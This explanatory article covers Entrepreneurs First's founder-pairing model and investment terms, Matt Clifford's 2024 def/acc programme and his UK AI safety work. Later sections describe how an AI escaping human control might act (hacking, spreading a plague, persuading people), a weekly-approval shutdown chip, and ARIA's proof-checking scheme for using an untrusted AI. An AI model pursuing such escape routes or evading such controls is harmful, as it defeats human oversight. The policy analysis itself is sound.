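# Entrepreneurs First, Matt Clifford and the def/acc startup programme

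## How Entrepreneurs First backs people before they have a company

Entrepreneurs First (EF) is an investor that pays individuals to find a cofounder and start a technology company before they have a team or an idea. Matt Clifford and Alice Bentinck founded it in London in 2011 as Entrepreneur First, and they call its approach talent investing. While most startup investors wait for companies to come to them, EF recruits a cohort of people who choose cofounders from among themselves. About three months later, it buys a share in the companies it likes best. By its own count, those companies were worth more than $16bn in March 2026. EF is also connected to AI policy through Clifford, who ran an EF programme in 2024 for founders of defensive technology (def/acc), helped set up the UK's AI safety body and now works for the AI developer Anthropic.

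The founders met at the consultancy McKinsey, where both had their first jobs. Clifford had studied history at Cambridge and taken a master's in political science at MIT, he recalled in Clare News' *Investing in talent*. They left McKinsey in 2011 with two ideas, EF and a dating app for friends of friends. Bentinck said in Sifted's *Entrepreneurs First CEO Alice Bentinck* (2025) that they dropped the app after a couple of prototypes because EF was getting busy. Clifford was chief executive until late 2023, when Bentinck took over and he became chair, a post he describes on his website as non-executive. He received an MBE in 2016 for services to business and a CBE in 2024 for services to AI.

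The pair also started Code First Girls, a social enterprise that teaches women to code for free and that separated from EF in 2014. They hoped it would produce more female founders, but Bentinck called the number of graduates who went on to found companies minuscule (Lewin, 2022, *Stripe founders back Entrepreneur First in latest $158m round of funding*). About a quarter of EF's companies had a woman among their founders at the time.

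### From scout to demo day

EF seeks out people to back, and when it had 120 staff, around 2022, more than half of them worked on finding talent. In its March 2026 funding announcement, EF said it has full-time scouts at universities including Stanford, MIT and Princeton. In *My Experience at Entrepreneur First*, Castillo (2023) says a recruiter wrote to him on LinkedIn. He filled in a form, had an interview, and moved to Berlin less than a month after receiving an offer.

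The interviewers have no product or market to judge, so they look for what EF calls "edge", a personal advantage in a technology or an industry. In McKinsey's *Entrepreneur First CEO Matt Clifford on early stage talent investing*, Clifford said they picture the person six months from now and ask what in their background could support a plausible story about a big company. About 60% of a cohort have a technical edge. In an interview published by the venture firm Greylock, Bentinck described the rest as "catalysts", restless people, often with some technical training, who can take a specialist's work to market. The test can be looser in practice. In *Discount entrepreneurship and the start-up accelerator*, Gibson recalls that in 2016 staff would not let him call himself primarily a generalist, so he claimed an edge in connected devices based on six months at a seismology company.

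Participants then work full-time for twelve weeks in a phase called Form. Under Entrepreneurs First's published terms, participants in London get a £6,000 grant. In exchange, EF gets an option to invest (Clifford, 2024, *Introducing def/acc at EF*). Participants owe nothing if they don't form a company or if EF decides not to invest.

Participants choose their own cofounders. Two people who like each other's ideas set themselves an ambitious goal for the next 48 hours, and Clifford advises them to watch whether each makes the other more productive. If not, they split up and return to the pool, and the staff work hard to make that feel normal. Bentinck argues that outside EF a bad match can take months to show, by which time there is a prototype to fight over. *Insights from doing Entrepreneur First (EF)*, an account by Not Sure If Obvious, a participant in the London cohort of winter 2023,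 says that everybody was in a pair by the second or third week, some changed partners in the fourth, many broke up and some panicked in the seventh, and everybody was in a pair again in the eighth. They paired up again by then because of a deadline, which in Castillo's cohort meant that anyone without a team after eight weeks had to leave, though with the full stipend.

Bentinck said 80% of participants end up with a cofounder, after trying about two and a half partners each. Castillo's Berlin cohort of roughly 50 people formed 49 teams, or about two per person if the teams were pairs, which is close to Bentinck's number of partners. But only 13 teams pitched for EF's money, and about half the participants had no team at the end. Perhaps the 80% includes people whose pairing later broke up, or the Berlin cohort was weak. For someone deciding whether to leave a job, it is safer to plan on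 the lower figure of about half.

The surviving teams pitch to EF's Investment Committee with a video, slides and a demo, and the committee also considers the views of staff who advised them. Castillo complained that staff also graded the regular check-ins, which pushed teams to try to impress them when they should have been asking hard questions. The committee turned his team down, but he wrote that he would do the programme again.

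Teams that get the money move to San Francisco for another twelve weeks, called Launch, which EF first tried as an experiment in early 2024. The phase ends with a demo day, when the companies pitch to outside investors. Bentinck said in March 2026 that many now raise $2m to $3m within three or four days (Lewin, 2026, *Entrepreneurs First crowned a unicorn following $200m fundraise*). EF also says that since the move its companies raise money in half the time and at twice the valuation. AI startups were booming in those years, and EF gave no figures for similar companies that stayed in Europe, so it is hard to tell how much the move to San Francisco contributed. EF instead offers US applicants up to $250,000 on the first day, or a $10,000 grant and three months' housing if they are still undecided.

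### What EF gets for its money

Bentinck (2024), in *Updating our global pre-seed investment offer to up to $250k*, set out the terms that EF still uses. EF invests the first $125,000 through a SAFE, a contract under which an investor pays now and receives shares at a later funding round. The SAFE converts into 8% of the company, which implies a value of about $1.56m ($125,000 ÷ 0.08) for a company that may be a few weeks old.

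A second $125,000 is optional and available only to founders who move to San Francisco and incorporate in Delaware. It comes through an MFN ("most favoured nation") SAFE, which sets no valuation of its own but lets the holder take the best terms the company gives to later SAFE investors. If the next investors agree a SAFE with a $10m valuation cap, the holder can take the same cap, and the MFN SAFE would convert into $125,000 ÷ $10m = 1.25% of the company. EF and its partner Transpose Platform would then have 9.25% between them for $250,000, before any dilution.

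The founders bear most of the dilution that follows. Entrepreneurs First's *Illustrative cap tables* use a $12.5m cap, which gives the MFN SAFE 1%. In these tables, later SAFEs and the first pool of employee shares leave EF's 8% unchanged, but a priced round reduces it. If new investors put $10m into a company valued at $40m before the round, they get 20% of it, and EF's 8% falls to 6.4%, or slightly less once the company tops up the employee pool.

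The 2026 terms are nearly the same as those of 2024, except that EF now contributes to the second $125,000, which Transpose used to supply alone. Earlier founders got much less cash. Gibson's cohort could get £10,000 and then a £70,000 loan convertible into shares, and in January 2023 the offer was £80,000.

EF's 8% is about what competitors charge. Y Combinator, the best-known American accelerator, takes 7% for its first $125,000, though it adds $375,000 on MFN terms, three times EF's second cheque. Antler, EF's closest rival in talent investing, pays £125,000 for 8.5% and lends a further £85,000 that converts into shares, according to Murphy (2025), in *Antler's New UK Terms*. Founders seem to get better terms in the wider market. Walker (2026), in *Is 8 Percent Equity for 125K from Accelerators Insane*, found that startups raising $1m on SAFEs give up about 10% at the median, which makes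 8% for an eighth of the money expensive. Walker was criticising smaller, lesser-known accelerators, however, and a startup that can raise $1m usually has more to show than two people who recently met. The London participant thought EF's price very fair for that reason. Arguably, though, 8% is cheap only for founders who would have had no company without EF, and expensive for the rest.

### Who funds EF

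McKinsey gave EF its first seed money, and KPMG, Microsoft and Sky were early sponsors, according to the article *Entrepreneurs First* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia entry. In 2017 Greylock led a $12.4m investment, and its partner Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, joined the board. EF raised a $115m fund in 2019 to pay for cohorts in six cities, according to UKTN's *Entrepreneur First raises $115m for new fund to invest in entrepreneurs* (2019). In June 2022 it raised $158m at a $560m valuation from investors including Patrick and John Collison of Stripe and Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, cofounders of DeepMind. Much of the 2019 expansion failed. EF left Hong Kong that year and closed in Berlin, Singapore and Toronto in 2023, and Bentinck told Sifted that returns in London had been far better.

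In March 2026 EF raised $200m at a valuation of $1.3bn. Most of the money, $130m, went to the management company that runs EF, rather than to the fund that invests in startups, and pays for EF to grow as a business. The valuation covers that business, not its stakes in startups. Bentinck runs EF and Clifford chairs it. EF did not say in its announcement how much of the company they still own.

### The AI companies

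Magic Pony Technology used neural networks to improve images. Its founders met on the programme, and Twitter bought the company about 18 months later, in 2016, and absorbed it. The price was up to $150m, according to press reports. Rob Bishop, one of the cofounders, later invested in EF's 2019 fund.

Guillaume Bouchard, Luis Ulloa and Sebastian Riedel founded Bloomsbury AI in 2015. The company built software to read documents and answer questions about them. Facebook bought the company in July 2018. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook acquires UK AI and natural language startup* (2018) gave a press estimate of $23m to $30m for the price. The product was still in development, and SiliconANGLE (2018) reported a suggestion that Facebook mainly wanted the staff. The staff joined Facebook's AI research office in London, according to First Capital's *Bloomsbury AI joins Facebook*.

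Tractable estimates damage to cars and houses from photographs so that insurers can settle claims faster. Co-founders Alex Dalyac and Razvan Ranca had never met before they joined EF's London cohort around 2014. The company reached a $1bn valuation in 2021, after its revenue reportedly grew 600% in two years, according to Insurance Post, and raised another $65m in July 2023. It is still in business, and Venkat Sathyamurthy replaced Dalyac as chief executive in September 2024, as he discussed in Insurance Post's *Q&A*.

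Unitary makes software that moderates online video by analysing images, sound and text together. Its cofounder Sasha Haco, who had worked on black holes with Stephen Hawking, told Maddyness that she joined EF to leave academia and met her cofounder there, the former Meta researcher James Thewlis. By October 2023 Unitary was classifying 6 million videos a day and had raised $15m, according to Paladin Capital Group's *Unitary Raises $15M Series A led by Creandum* (2023). Unitary has since described its product as AI moderation agents.

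Bentinck now names two AI companies among EF's winners. PolyAI makes voice agents for businesses, and Gensyn pools computing power for machine learning.

### Would these founders exist anyway?

EF's case is that the supply of founders can grow. Clifford told McKinsey that accelerators and venture funds behave as if the number of founders were fixed, and that EF exists to create companies that would not otherwise be started. When he and Bentinck graduated, ambitious people in London went into banking or consulting, while in Singapore, Bentinck noticed, they joined the government. Most had never considered starting a company because they knew nobody who did it. A stipend and being around others who have also quit their jobs might change that, and Tractable, which two strangers built from nothing, looks like proof. The London participant had four months of savings left and would otherwise have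 gone back to looking for work. EF also does not need most of its companies to succeed, because in venture capital a few very large successes pay for all the failures.

It is hard to tell how much EF helps people become founders, because it picks people who look like founders already, and some of them would surely have started companies without it. EF notes in its profile of Tractable that Dalyac had already worked at Rocket Internet, a firm whose business was launching startups. Castillo planned to keep building a company after EF turned him down. Measuring EF's effect would require a comparison group, and EF has not published one. Tens of thousands of people have applied, so EF could count how many of those it narrowly rejected founded companies anyway, which would be better evidence than success stories.

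Dependence on winners is also riskier for a participant, who has at most one company, than for an investor with a share in every surviving company. In 2022 EF counted 626 companies, of which 450 were still going, with a combined value of over $10bn. That averages about $22m per survivor, but Tractable alone, at its 2021 valuation, would have made up around a tenth of the total.

Some teams also break up. Gibson and his first partner moved from smart plugs for fridges to solar forecasting to energy trading and back to fridges, without building any of them. He got through the first investment committee with his second partner and then quit. The partner told him that their four months had been a complete waste. A split wastes little time only if it comes early, and a deadline for pairing up may produce some teams that should never have formed. It is unclear whether EF's funded teams break up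 more often than others. Carta's *Cofounder Breakups Are Becoming Slightly More Common* reports that 20.3% of startups founded in 2017 lost a founder by their fourth year, but EF has published no equivalent figure.

Gibson also argues that the way funds like EF's charge gives their managers a reason to want high paper values. Such funds typically take a fee of about 2% of the money they manage, he writes, plus a fifth of the profits. The fee is certain and the profits are not, so a manager's surest way to earn more is to raise a bigger fund, and a high paper value for the portfolio helps with that. Gibson is too pessimistic when he assumes that 99% of the companies fail, but his point about paper values is a good reason to examine EF's valuations closely.

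### The $16bn portfolio

| Date of figure | Value of EF's companies | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | $1.5bn | UKTN |
| 2021 | $3bn | Entrepreneurs First, in 2026 |
| June 2022 | over $10bn | Lewin, in 2022 |
| July 2025 | $13bn | Sifted |
| March 2026 | over $16bn | Entrepreneurs First, in 2026 |

The second and third rows seem inconsistent. EF's 2026 announcement dates the $3bn to 2021, "when they last raised", but EF last raised in June 2022, when the published figure was over $10bn. Clifford also gave Clare News the $10bn figure. Values climbed steeply in 2021, so both numbers could be right for different months, or EF may have changed how it counts. The portfolio has grown more than fivefold if the starting value was $3bn, or by about 60% in nearly four years if it was $10bn.

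These figures are the values of whole companies, and EF owns a small part of each. If it held 6% of each, roughly what its current deal would leave it with after one priced round, its stakes would be worth a little under $1bn on paper, and the investors in its funds would have first claim on most of that. The real average could be well above or below 6%, because older companies joined on different terms and have raised more rounds.

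Bentinck told Lewin in March 2026 that EF had not yet sold any of its stakes or begun actively to generate returns. That seems to conflict with the 2022 report that EF's first cohort brought investors 17 times their money. The most likely explanation is that Bentinck meant sales EF chose to make, and wasn't counting acquisitions by companies such as Twitter or Facebook, in which every shareholder gets paid. Either way, most of the $16bn is based on prices that other investors agreed for shares in private companies, and EF has not tested those prices by selling its own holdings.

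### British founders, American companies

EF's founders express its views on British policy. Clifford has advised governments directly and campaigns for faster growth under the slogan "Make the UK Rich Again". Bentinck has concentrated on talent. She told Sifted in 2025 that Brexit was a really bad idea, that it had changed how people abroad thought about coming to Britain, and that if she were in government she would be "very paranoid" about the supply of new international talent. She did not propose a particular visa. EF has an interest in this issue because it recruits worldwide for its London cohort and helps some recruits with their visa applications.

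According to EF's 2026 announcement, all its companies also incorporate in the US and build from San Francisco, where around 60% of founders settle permanently. About the same share come from Europe. EF's published terms are less strict. They still provide for companies that incorporate in the UK, France or India, with equivalent contracts for the first $125,000, but the other half of the money, a second $125,000, requires a Delaware company.

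Some European investors and founders object that this drains the local supply of good companies. Bentinck replies that Britain should want successful British founders, wherever their companies are, because they will come back to expand or to start again. That may prove true, but the benefit would come later and no one has yet measured it. Bentinck herself warns about the UK's tighter supply of talent. In July 2025 EF had no plans to move its own headquarters to the US, but by March 2026 it described itself as based in San Francisco.

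## The def/acc programme for companies that build defensive technology

Def/acc, short for defensive acceleration, was the theme of the cohort that Clifford ran in 2024. The term means speeding up the development of technology that protects people from major threats, including advanced AI. The name comes from a 2023 argument among technologists about how fast AI should advance.

One camp called itself e/acc, for effective accelerationism. Its supporters hold that technological progress has brought enormous benefits, and that speeding it up, including in AI, will bring more of them sooner. They argue that delay also harms people, such as patients who die while a regulator is still reviewing a drug that would have saved them. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar case in a "techno-optimist manifesto" in October 2023. Vitalik Buterin, cofounder of the blockchain Ethereum, responded a month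 later with a 10,000-word essay (Fortune, 2023).

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed with e/acc that delay does harm, but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He proposed d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He argued that society should favour technologies that make protecting people easier than attacking them, preferably without giving more power to a central authority. His model is Switzerland, where mountains deter invaders and so help a country with a weak central government survive. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, already had a similar idea called differential technology development.

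Buterin's examples of defensive technology include infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, such as the Starlink satellite internet service in Ukraine. To protect against pandemics, he wants cleaner indoor air, wastewater monitoring and vaccines that people can make locally. His defences against hackers include secure chips in phones and cryptographic proofs that let people show they are citizens of a country without revealing their identity. To counter misinformation, he praises Community Notes, the Twitter feature that displays corrections when users from across the political spectrum approve of them.

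He doubts that the pursuit of profit will produce enough of this. He points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty, and that solar panels became cheap because people spent decades pushing companies and governments to fund the research. Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that markets undersupply safety because it is often a public good. It protects people whether or not they have paid, so its providers can't collect most of its value. The makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

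### What Clifford kept and what he dropped

Clifford pointed applicants to both Buterin and Nielsen when he launched def/acc. He kept the central claim that the answer to a dangerous technology is often another technology, along with Buterin's concern with human agency, but his definition leaves out decentralisation. Clifford wanted better missile defence and asked what tools governments would need against terrorists.

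Buterin is warier of states. He objected to e/acc's enthusiasm for military technology because it seems to assume that the dominant power will reliably be on the right side. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) also warned against pursuing defence without decentralisation, since the central authority can itself be the source of the danger. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.

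Dropping decentralisation makes def/acc much easier for a venture investor to fund. Balvi, a pandemic defence fund that Buterin supports, requires its projects to be open source, and Buterin concedes that minimising central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models". EF needs companies that can become very valuable, and such companies usually own something that others can't copy. The democratic part of d/acc did remain in the publicity. Microsoft, which offered the cohort's startups up to $350,000 in cloud computing credits, said def/acc should preserve democratic values and open institutions, among other things.

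Clifford set out his own case for defensive technology in May 2024, using nuclear war as an example. He wrote that people can "blunt the spear", by banning or regulating a dangerous technology, or "strengthen the shield", by building better defences. He had spent part of 2023 on government work, helping to create the AI Safety Institute and negotiating for the Bletchley summit, and he chose defence as his way to contribute from the private sector. He didn't claim that technology alone would be enough, but he called better defensive technology "close to a free lunch" whatever one believes about regulation.

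Def/acc is attractive because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on better pandemic detection, and nobody has to stop what they are doing. Missile defence is an awkward example, though, because if one nuclear power came close to a reliable shield, its rivals would have a reason to build more missiles or to strike before the shield was ready. Pandemic detection has no such drawback, so some defences involve much smaller trade-offs than others.

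For AI, Clifford wanted founders to work on these problems:

- making a world with millions or billions of capable AI agents go well
- equipping governments against terrorists and others who may have far stronger cyberattack tools than today
- preserving a shared sense of reality when the information environment is hostile, perhaps with "Community notes for everything"
- preserving or increasing human agency once AI is powerful
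- preventing, detecting or limiting another pandemic, whether natural or engineered.

### The 2024 cohort

Clifford planned a small cohort in London, which participants had to join by 2 September 2024. They got EF's usual stipend and investment terms, but Clifford ran the programme himself and promised to advise every team that EF funded. He also accepted applications from teams that were already building something. He planned to take very few of these, and they would get EF's investment at the start rather than after twelve weeks.

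The advisers were unusually senior for a programme of this size. Eric Schmidt had run Google, Kate Bingham had chaired the UK's Vaccine Taskforce, and Patrick Vallance had been the government's chief scientific adviser. Jack Clark is a cofounder of Anthropic, and Jason Matheny ran the research organisation RAND. EF also recruited among people who already worried about AI. It extended the application deadline for listeners of Buterin's interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives advice on high-impact careers.

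The companies that came out of the cohort are harder to identify. EF's two twelve-week phases would have ended around February 2025, and three of the companies it presented at its demo day that April work in security or defence. HelmGuard AI sells cybersecurity software and had pilots at financial firms. Parakeet Security protects voice AI systems and had six pilots. Mutable Tactics makes software for robots that work together, starting with military ones, and had beaten 75 teams in a Danish-Ukrainian counter-drone competition. EF doesn't say in its descriptions which programme these companies came through, so only their timing and subject connect them to def/acc. Pilots in April 2025 are also poor evidence of how a company is doing in late 2026.

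Asymmetric Security, an EF portfolio company that investigates cyberattacks, is a better example of what Clifford had in mind, although it may not have come from the def/acc cohort. Startup Mag named Clifford as one of the company's angel investors. The company started in 2025 and has raised $4.2m, according to SecurityWeek's *Asymmetric Security Emerges From Stealth With $4.2 Million in Funding*.

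One threat Asymmetric Security addresses is business email compromise, in which criminals break into or imitate a company's email account, often to divert payments. VentureBeat reported that investigators usually spend seven to ten days going through logs and email headers by hand to find out where the attack began. Asymmetric uses AI to speed this up. The company said in a job advert, *Founding Engineer* (2026), that its platform had helped investigators handle hundreds of attacks. Its customers are businesses that need an attack investigated, and its lead investor, Susa Ventures, expects this work to help it enter the wider corporate security market.

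If Asymmetric succeeds, victims will lose less money and get intruders out sooner. Its effect on catastrophic AI risk is less direct. The company also builds training scenarios and tests to improve the defensive abilities of frontier AI labs, and automated investigation might one day catch an AI system that is breaking into computers. But an investigation starts after a break-in, so it wouldn't help if the first break-in were itself catastrophic.

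### The hackathon with BlueDot

Microsoft invited people to register their interest in future def/acc cohorts, but Clifford doesn't appear to have run another. On his website in late 2026, he describes def/acc as a programme he ran in 2024. EF returned to the subject in the second half of 2025 with a one-day hackathon on AI security.

Two interns organised the event in two weeks, largely without asking permission. Prince and Josh wrote that EF tolerated it but wasn't going to spend much on it, so most of the money came from BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people to work on AI safety. More than 160 people registered for about 30 places, and the organisers interviewed the most promising. Clifford gave the opening talk. A dozen teams worked for 12 hours, and three shared £2,000 in prizes.

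Every project had to contribute to AI safety and have the potential to become a business that venture investors would back. Entrepreneurs First's event page, *AI Security Hackathon*, listed ideas such as software to detect fraud that uses AI-generated voices and toolkits for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The interns had changed "safety" to "security" in the title to broaden its appeal. They and the sponsors were pleased enough to plan another hackathon for 22 November. So there is some demand among safety researchers for this route, though a prototype built in 12 hours would need much more work to become a company, and more still to reduce risk.

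### Can startups reduce AI risk?

Prince and Josh argue for startups on the grounds that impact equals magnitude times direction. Most people in AI safety, they argue, choose work that clearly points in the right direction, such as independent research, and neglect how much they can do. A charity can grow only as fast as its donors allow, while a successful startup can raise large sums and hire quickly. This matters because existing safety organisations can't absorb everyone who wants to work in the field. The interns cite companies such as Goodfire and Lakera as signs that AI safety startups can work.

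The formula also implies that more magnitude does more harm if the direction is negative. A founder may start with a safety product and find that customers want something else. The interns admit that keeping a growing company on course is tough. The only method they offer is to find founders and staff who care about the mission, which gives little protection once outside investors own much of the company.

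Even a company that stays on course may build something attackers can use, such as a red-teaming toolkit, which finds weaknesses for whoever runs it. Nielsen thinks it is surprisingly difficult to sort technologies into offensive and defensive, because most have both uses, and he notes that many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive. Buterin had already acknowledged in his essay that some technologies are both. He argued that people also disagree about what counts as freedom, and that unclear cases at the edges are no reason to give up the principle. His argument holds for air filters, which are hard to turn into weapons. In cybersecurity, however, unclear cases are a large part of the market, so an investor would have to ask who gets the tool first and whether defenders can fix faults faster than attackers exploit them.

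Defensive companies also need paying customers. Asymmetric can charge a company for investigating an attack on it, but a firm that lowers everyone's risk of a pandemic has no obvious customer. Governments are one option, and the biodefence startup Valthos expects the US government to be a primary customer, according to Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI backs a new venture trying to thwart AI bio attacks*. AI developers are another possible source of money. TechInformed reported that OpenAI led a $15m investment in Red Queen Bio, which plans to prepare medical countermeasures to biological threats that AI makes possible. Red Queen Bio will still need customers to earn revenue.

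By 2025 Buterin had moved towards changing the market for defensive technology. He supports new ways to fund public goods, and suggests making owners of computers or other equipment liable if an AI system hijacks their equipment and causes a catastrophe. Liability would give owners a strong reason to buy better security, which would help startups like those Clifford wanted. But it would require a law, so defensive technology may sell best where governments have also introduced some regulation.

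Many defensive companies will have little to do with catastrophic AI risk. In *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship*, a guide on the AI safety research website the Alignment Forum, Chris_Leong expected def/acc to produce a wide variety of startups. Some might reduce existential risk, the guide says, while others might make autonomous weapons or diagnostic medical software, which generally wouldn't increase that risk but might not reduce it either. Clifford could fairly answer that he never limited def/acc to AI, and that protection against cybercrime or disease is worth having for its own sake. But the number of def/acc companies, or their combined value, would be a poor measure of how much safer AI had become.

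The hardest case is an AI system that escapes human control. Buterin argues that ordinary defences would still matter, because such a system would have to act by some means, such as hacking computers, releasing a plague or persuading people to help it, and there are defences against each. But if the system were far more capable than people, defenders would have to cover every route, including ones they hadn't thought of. The successes in Buterin's first essay, such as cleaner air and the recovering ozone layer, were also repairs made over decades, after the damage had begun.

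The objection Buterin found most compelling is that AI might advance too quickly for all these defences to be ready. Critics in AI safety told him that AI as capable as humans might be three years away, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them, another three. He now accepts that slowing AI down may be necessary. If liability rules weren't enough, he would put a chip in industrial AI hardware that shuts the hardware down unless three international bodies sign an approval every week. These bodies could then cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. He regards even this as a stopgap, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

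Nielsen doubts that defence can be enough in the long run. He worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivially easy to make once someone knew how. If none exist, he thinks d/acc is very sensible. If they do, he thinks the only sensible strategy is to avoid discovering them, and defensive technology doesn't prevent discovery.

Clifford presented better defences as worth building whatever else governments do, and these objections don't refute that modest claim. They are strong reasons not to rely on startups alone, though. A startup could design Buterin's chip, but only governments could make every manufacturer install it.

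## Matt Clifford's work for the UK government on AI safety and growth

Clifford was writing about AI safety before he advised any government on it. From 2018 to 2022 he sent out a weekly newsletter, Thoughts in Between, on AI, geopolitics and how science is organised. In *TiB 200*, an issue from early 2022, he called AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, "an important and difficult problem". The item, headed "A step forward in AI alignment?", discussed new work by OpenAI on its GPT-3 model. GPT-3 predicted the next word of a text, so it often failed to do what a user asked, and OpenAI had used people's ratings of its answers to reduce these failures. Clifford's interest in alignment predated ChatGPT's release that November and the alarm that followed.

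### The two-year forecast

In June 2023, while advising the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on a new AI taskforce, Clifford gave an interview to TalkTV. The heads of several AI companies had just signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The presenter asked Clifford what chance he would give that AI could wipe out humanity. "I think it is not zero," he replied, according to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons within two* (2023).

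Clifford was more worried about what people might do with AI in the near term. He said the models expected in two years' time could pose "really very dangerous threats to humans that could kill many humans – not all humans", such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. He put the prediction that computers would surpass human intelligence in two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum". He also said that nobody yet knew how to control these models and that AI needed global regulation.

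The headlines were simpler than Clifford's remarks. Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years warns Sunak adviser* said society might have only two years to save the world. It also misreported his "not zero" as "zero", so the same article made him sound both more and less alarmed than he was. Clifford replied on Twitter that the risks were real but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance here". He said the headlines did not reflect his views, according to IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk Prime Minister’s adviser warns*, but he did not withdraw the forecast.

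The two years ended in June 2025. No biological or cyber attack made with AI is known to have killed large numbers of people, then or since. But Clifford was forecasting what models would make possible, and on that he was closer to being right. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make biological or chemical weapons. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that by October 2026 the head of MI5 was describing rogue actors' interest in AI for biological weapons. Neither proves that an attacker could succeed. Clifford seems to have identified the right dangers but may have expected them a little too soon.

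He was less consistent about present risks. He told TalkTV that people could use AI "today" to create new recipes for biological weapons, but in November 2023 he told MPs that the risk from existing models was "relatively low". Both statements could be true if a recipe is of little use without laboratory skills, but few viewers would have understood him that way.

### The Taskforce

Clifford says he led the design work for the Frontier AI Taskforce, the body that became AISI. The taskforce was meant to give the government its own experts who could test powerful models, so that it would not have to rely on what the developers reported. He and Emran Mian, a senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, explained the reasoning to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

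OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. Clifford thought this was responsible, but it had been possible only because OpenAI had no serious competitor then. Once rivals existed, each month of testing would mean a month without sales. Companies also lacked the secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks needed to test for the worst misuse. Mian added that there was good reason for public funding because the science of testing was so new.

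Clifford also said that governments should test a model in whatever form the public will get it. If people will use it through a chatbot, testers can do the same. If customers will be able to retrain it on their own data, testers must try that too, and they need the whole model if the developer plans to publish it. The UK had also negotiated "logging-free access", which meant that developers would not use the testers' questions to train future models, since questions about ways to misuse a model might teach it those methods.

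Clifford can take credit for the Taskforce's design, but the investor Ian Hogarth, who chaired it, did much of the work of building it. He and the officials turned it into an organisation that people wanted to join. He assembled an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The government provided £100m over two financial years and promised to continue funding it at that level until the end of the decade.

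### What Bletchley committed anyone to

Sunak decided in the summer of 2023 to hold a summit on AI safety, and appointed Clifford and Jonathan Black as representatives to prepare it. Clifford took leave from EF, while Black was on leave from the civil service for a fellowship at Oxford. Clifford arrived at the department ten weeks before he gave evidence to MPs on 8 November, and he left two days later.

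At the summit, 28 countries, including the US and China, signed the Bletchley declaration. It described frontier AI, its risks and how countries might work together on them. Clifford told MPs that it was not a treaty and created no formal obligations. The countries also agreed to commission a report on the state of the science, chaired by Bengio and loosely modelled on the UN climate panel's work. In January 2025 the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), sent MPs the final version, the International AI Safety Report.

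In a separate agreement, nine companies agreed to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release, working with the governments of the G7, Singapore, South Korea and Australia. Seven of the companies had already made voluntary promises to the White House, and the UK added the French company Mistral and a company run by Elon Musk. Clifford called the agreement a landmark because it set out a role for the state in testing. But when an MP pressed him, he said that it wasn't a law and that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

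According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the same Commons committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, contrary to the agreement.

China's presence caused more argument at the time. Liz Truss asked Sunak, her successor, to withdraw the invitation because she saw China as a security threat. After the summit, there were reports that China had refused to sign up to testing. Clifford denied any disagreement. He said China had taken part in the second day's track for ministers from all 28 countries, and that the UK had never meant to invite it to the other track, where close allies discussed intrusive safety tests with the companies.

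He argued for inviting China because it was by most measures the second-biggest power in AI, so an international agreement without it would cover much less. He justified leaving it out of the testing on the grounds that Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China. That reason is much weaker now. The committee warned in its 2026 report that Chinese models are cheap, that anyone can download many of them, and that they could become widely embedded in the British economy. The 2023 testing agreement does not cover their developers.

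Clifford and Black led the negotiations, but much else was outside their control. Sunak chaired the session with the companies and announced the testing agreement, and the technology secretary chaired the ministers' track. Officials did the work on regulation. When MPs asked why there was no AI bill, Mian answered that ministers had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed.

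### ARIA and Safeguarded AI

Clifford also chaired ARIA, the public agency for high-risk research, from 2022 until September 2026. ARIA's main AI safety programme is Safeguarded AI, which has a budget of £59m and was designed by the mathematician David Dalrymple. It aims to get useful work from a powerful AI system without having to trust it.

An electricity grid shows how this could work:

1. Experts, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world. For a grid, this would cover how power flows, how demand varies and how often equipment fails.
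2. They write a safety specification, which states exactly which outcomes are acceptable. It might set a maximum probability of a blackout.
3. The AI system proposes a way to run the grid, together with a proof that under the model its proposal meets the specification. A separate and much simpler program checks the proof. If the check fails, the grid's operators don't use the proposal.

The scheme relies on proofs being far easier to check than to find. People could therefore use a plan they didn't fully understand, from a system whose motives they couldn't inspect. However, the proof covers only what is in the model, so it wouldn't rule out a grid failure that the model leaves out. Engineers understand grids well, but nobody has a comparable model of how a person will respond to advice or how a new organism will spread. The approach therefore looks most promising for well-understood machinery,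 which accounts for only a small part of what people want from AI.

Safeguarded AI began funding researchers in 2024. ARIA's programmes normally last three to five years, so this one would end between 2027 and 2029. ARIA's current chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, has relevant experience, having once led a project at the US defence research agency DARPA to create provably secure software for military vehicles (Lewin, 2025, *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA*).

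Clifford did not run the programme. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Fisher's predecessor, Ilan Gur, described how ARIA makes decisions. Programme directors develop an idea, publish it for comment and choose the projects, but they need internal approval for the budget. Gur said that he approved projects, and that ARIA informs a committee of the board about each programme but does not ask it to make the decisions. Clifford's most direct influence was probably on who led the agency. He reported to MPs on the search for Gur's successor, which drew 330 applicants.

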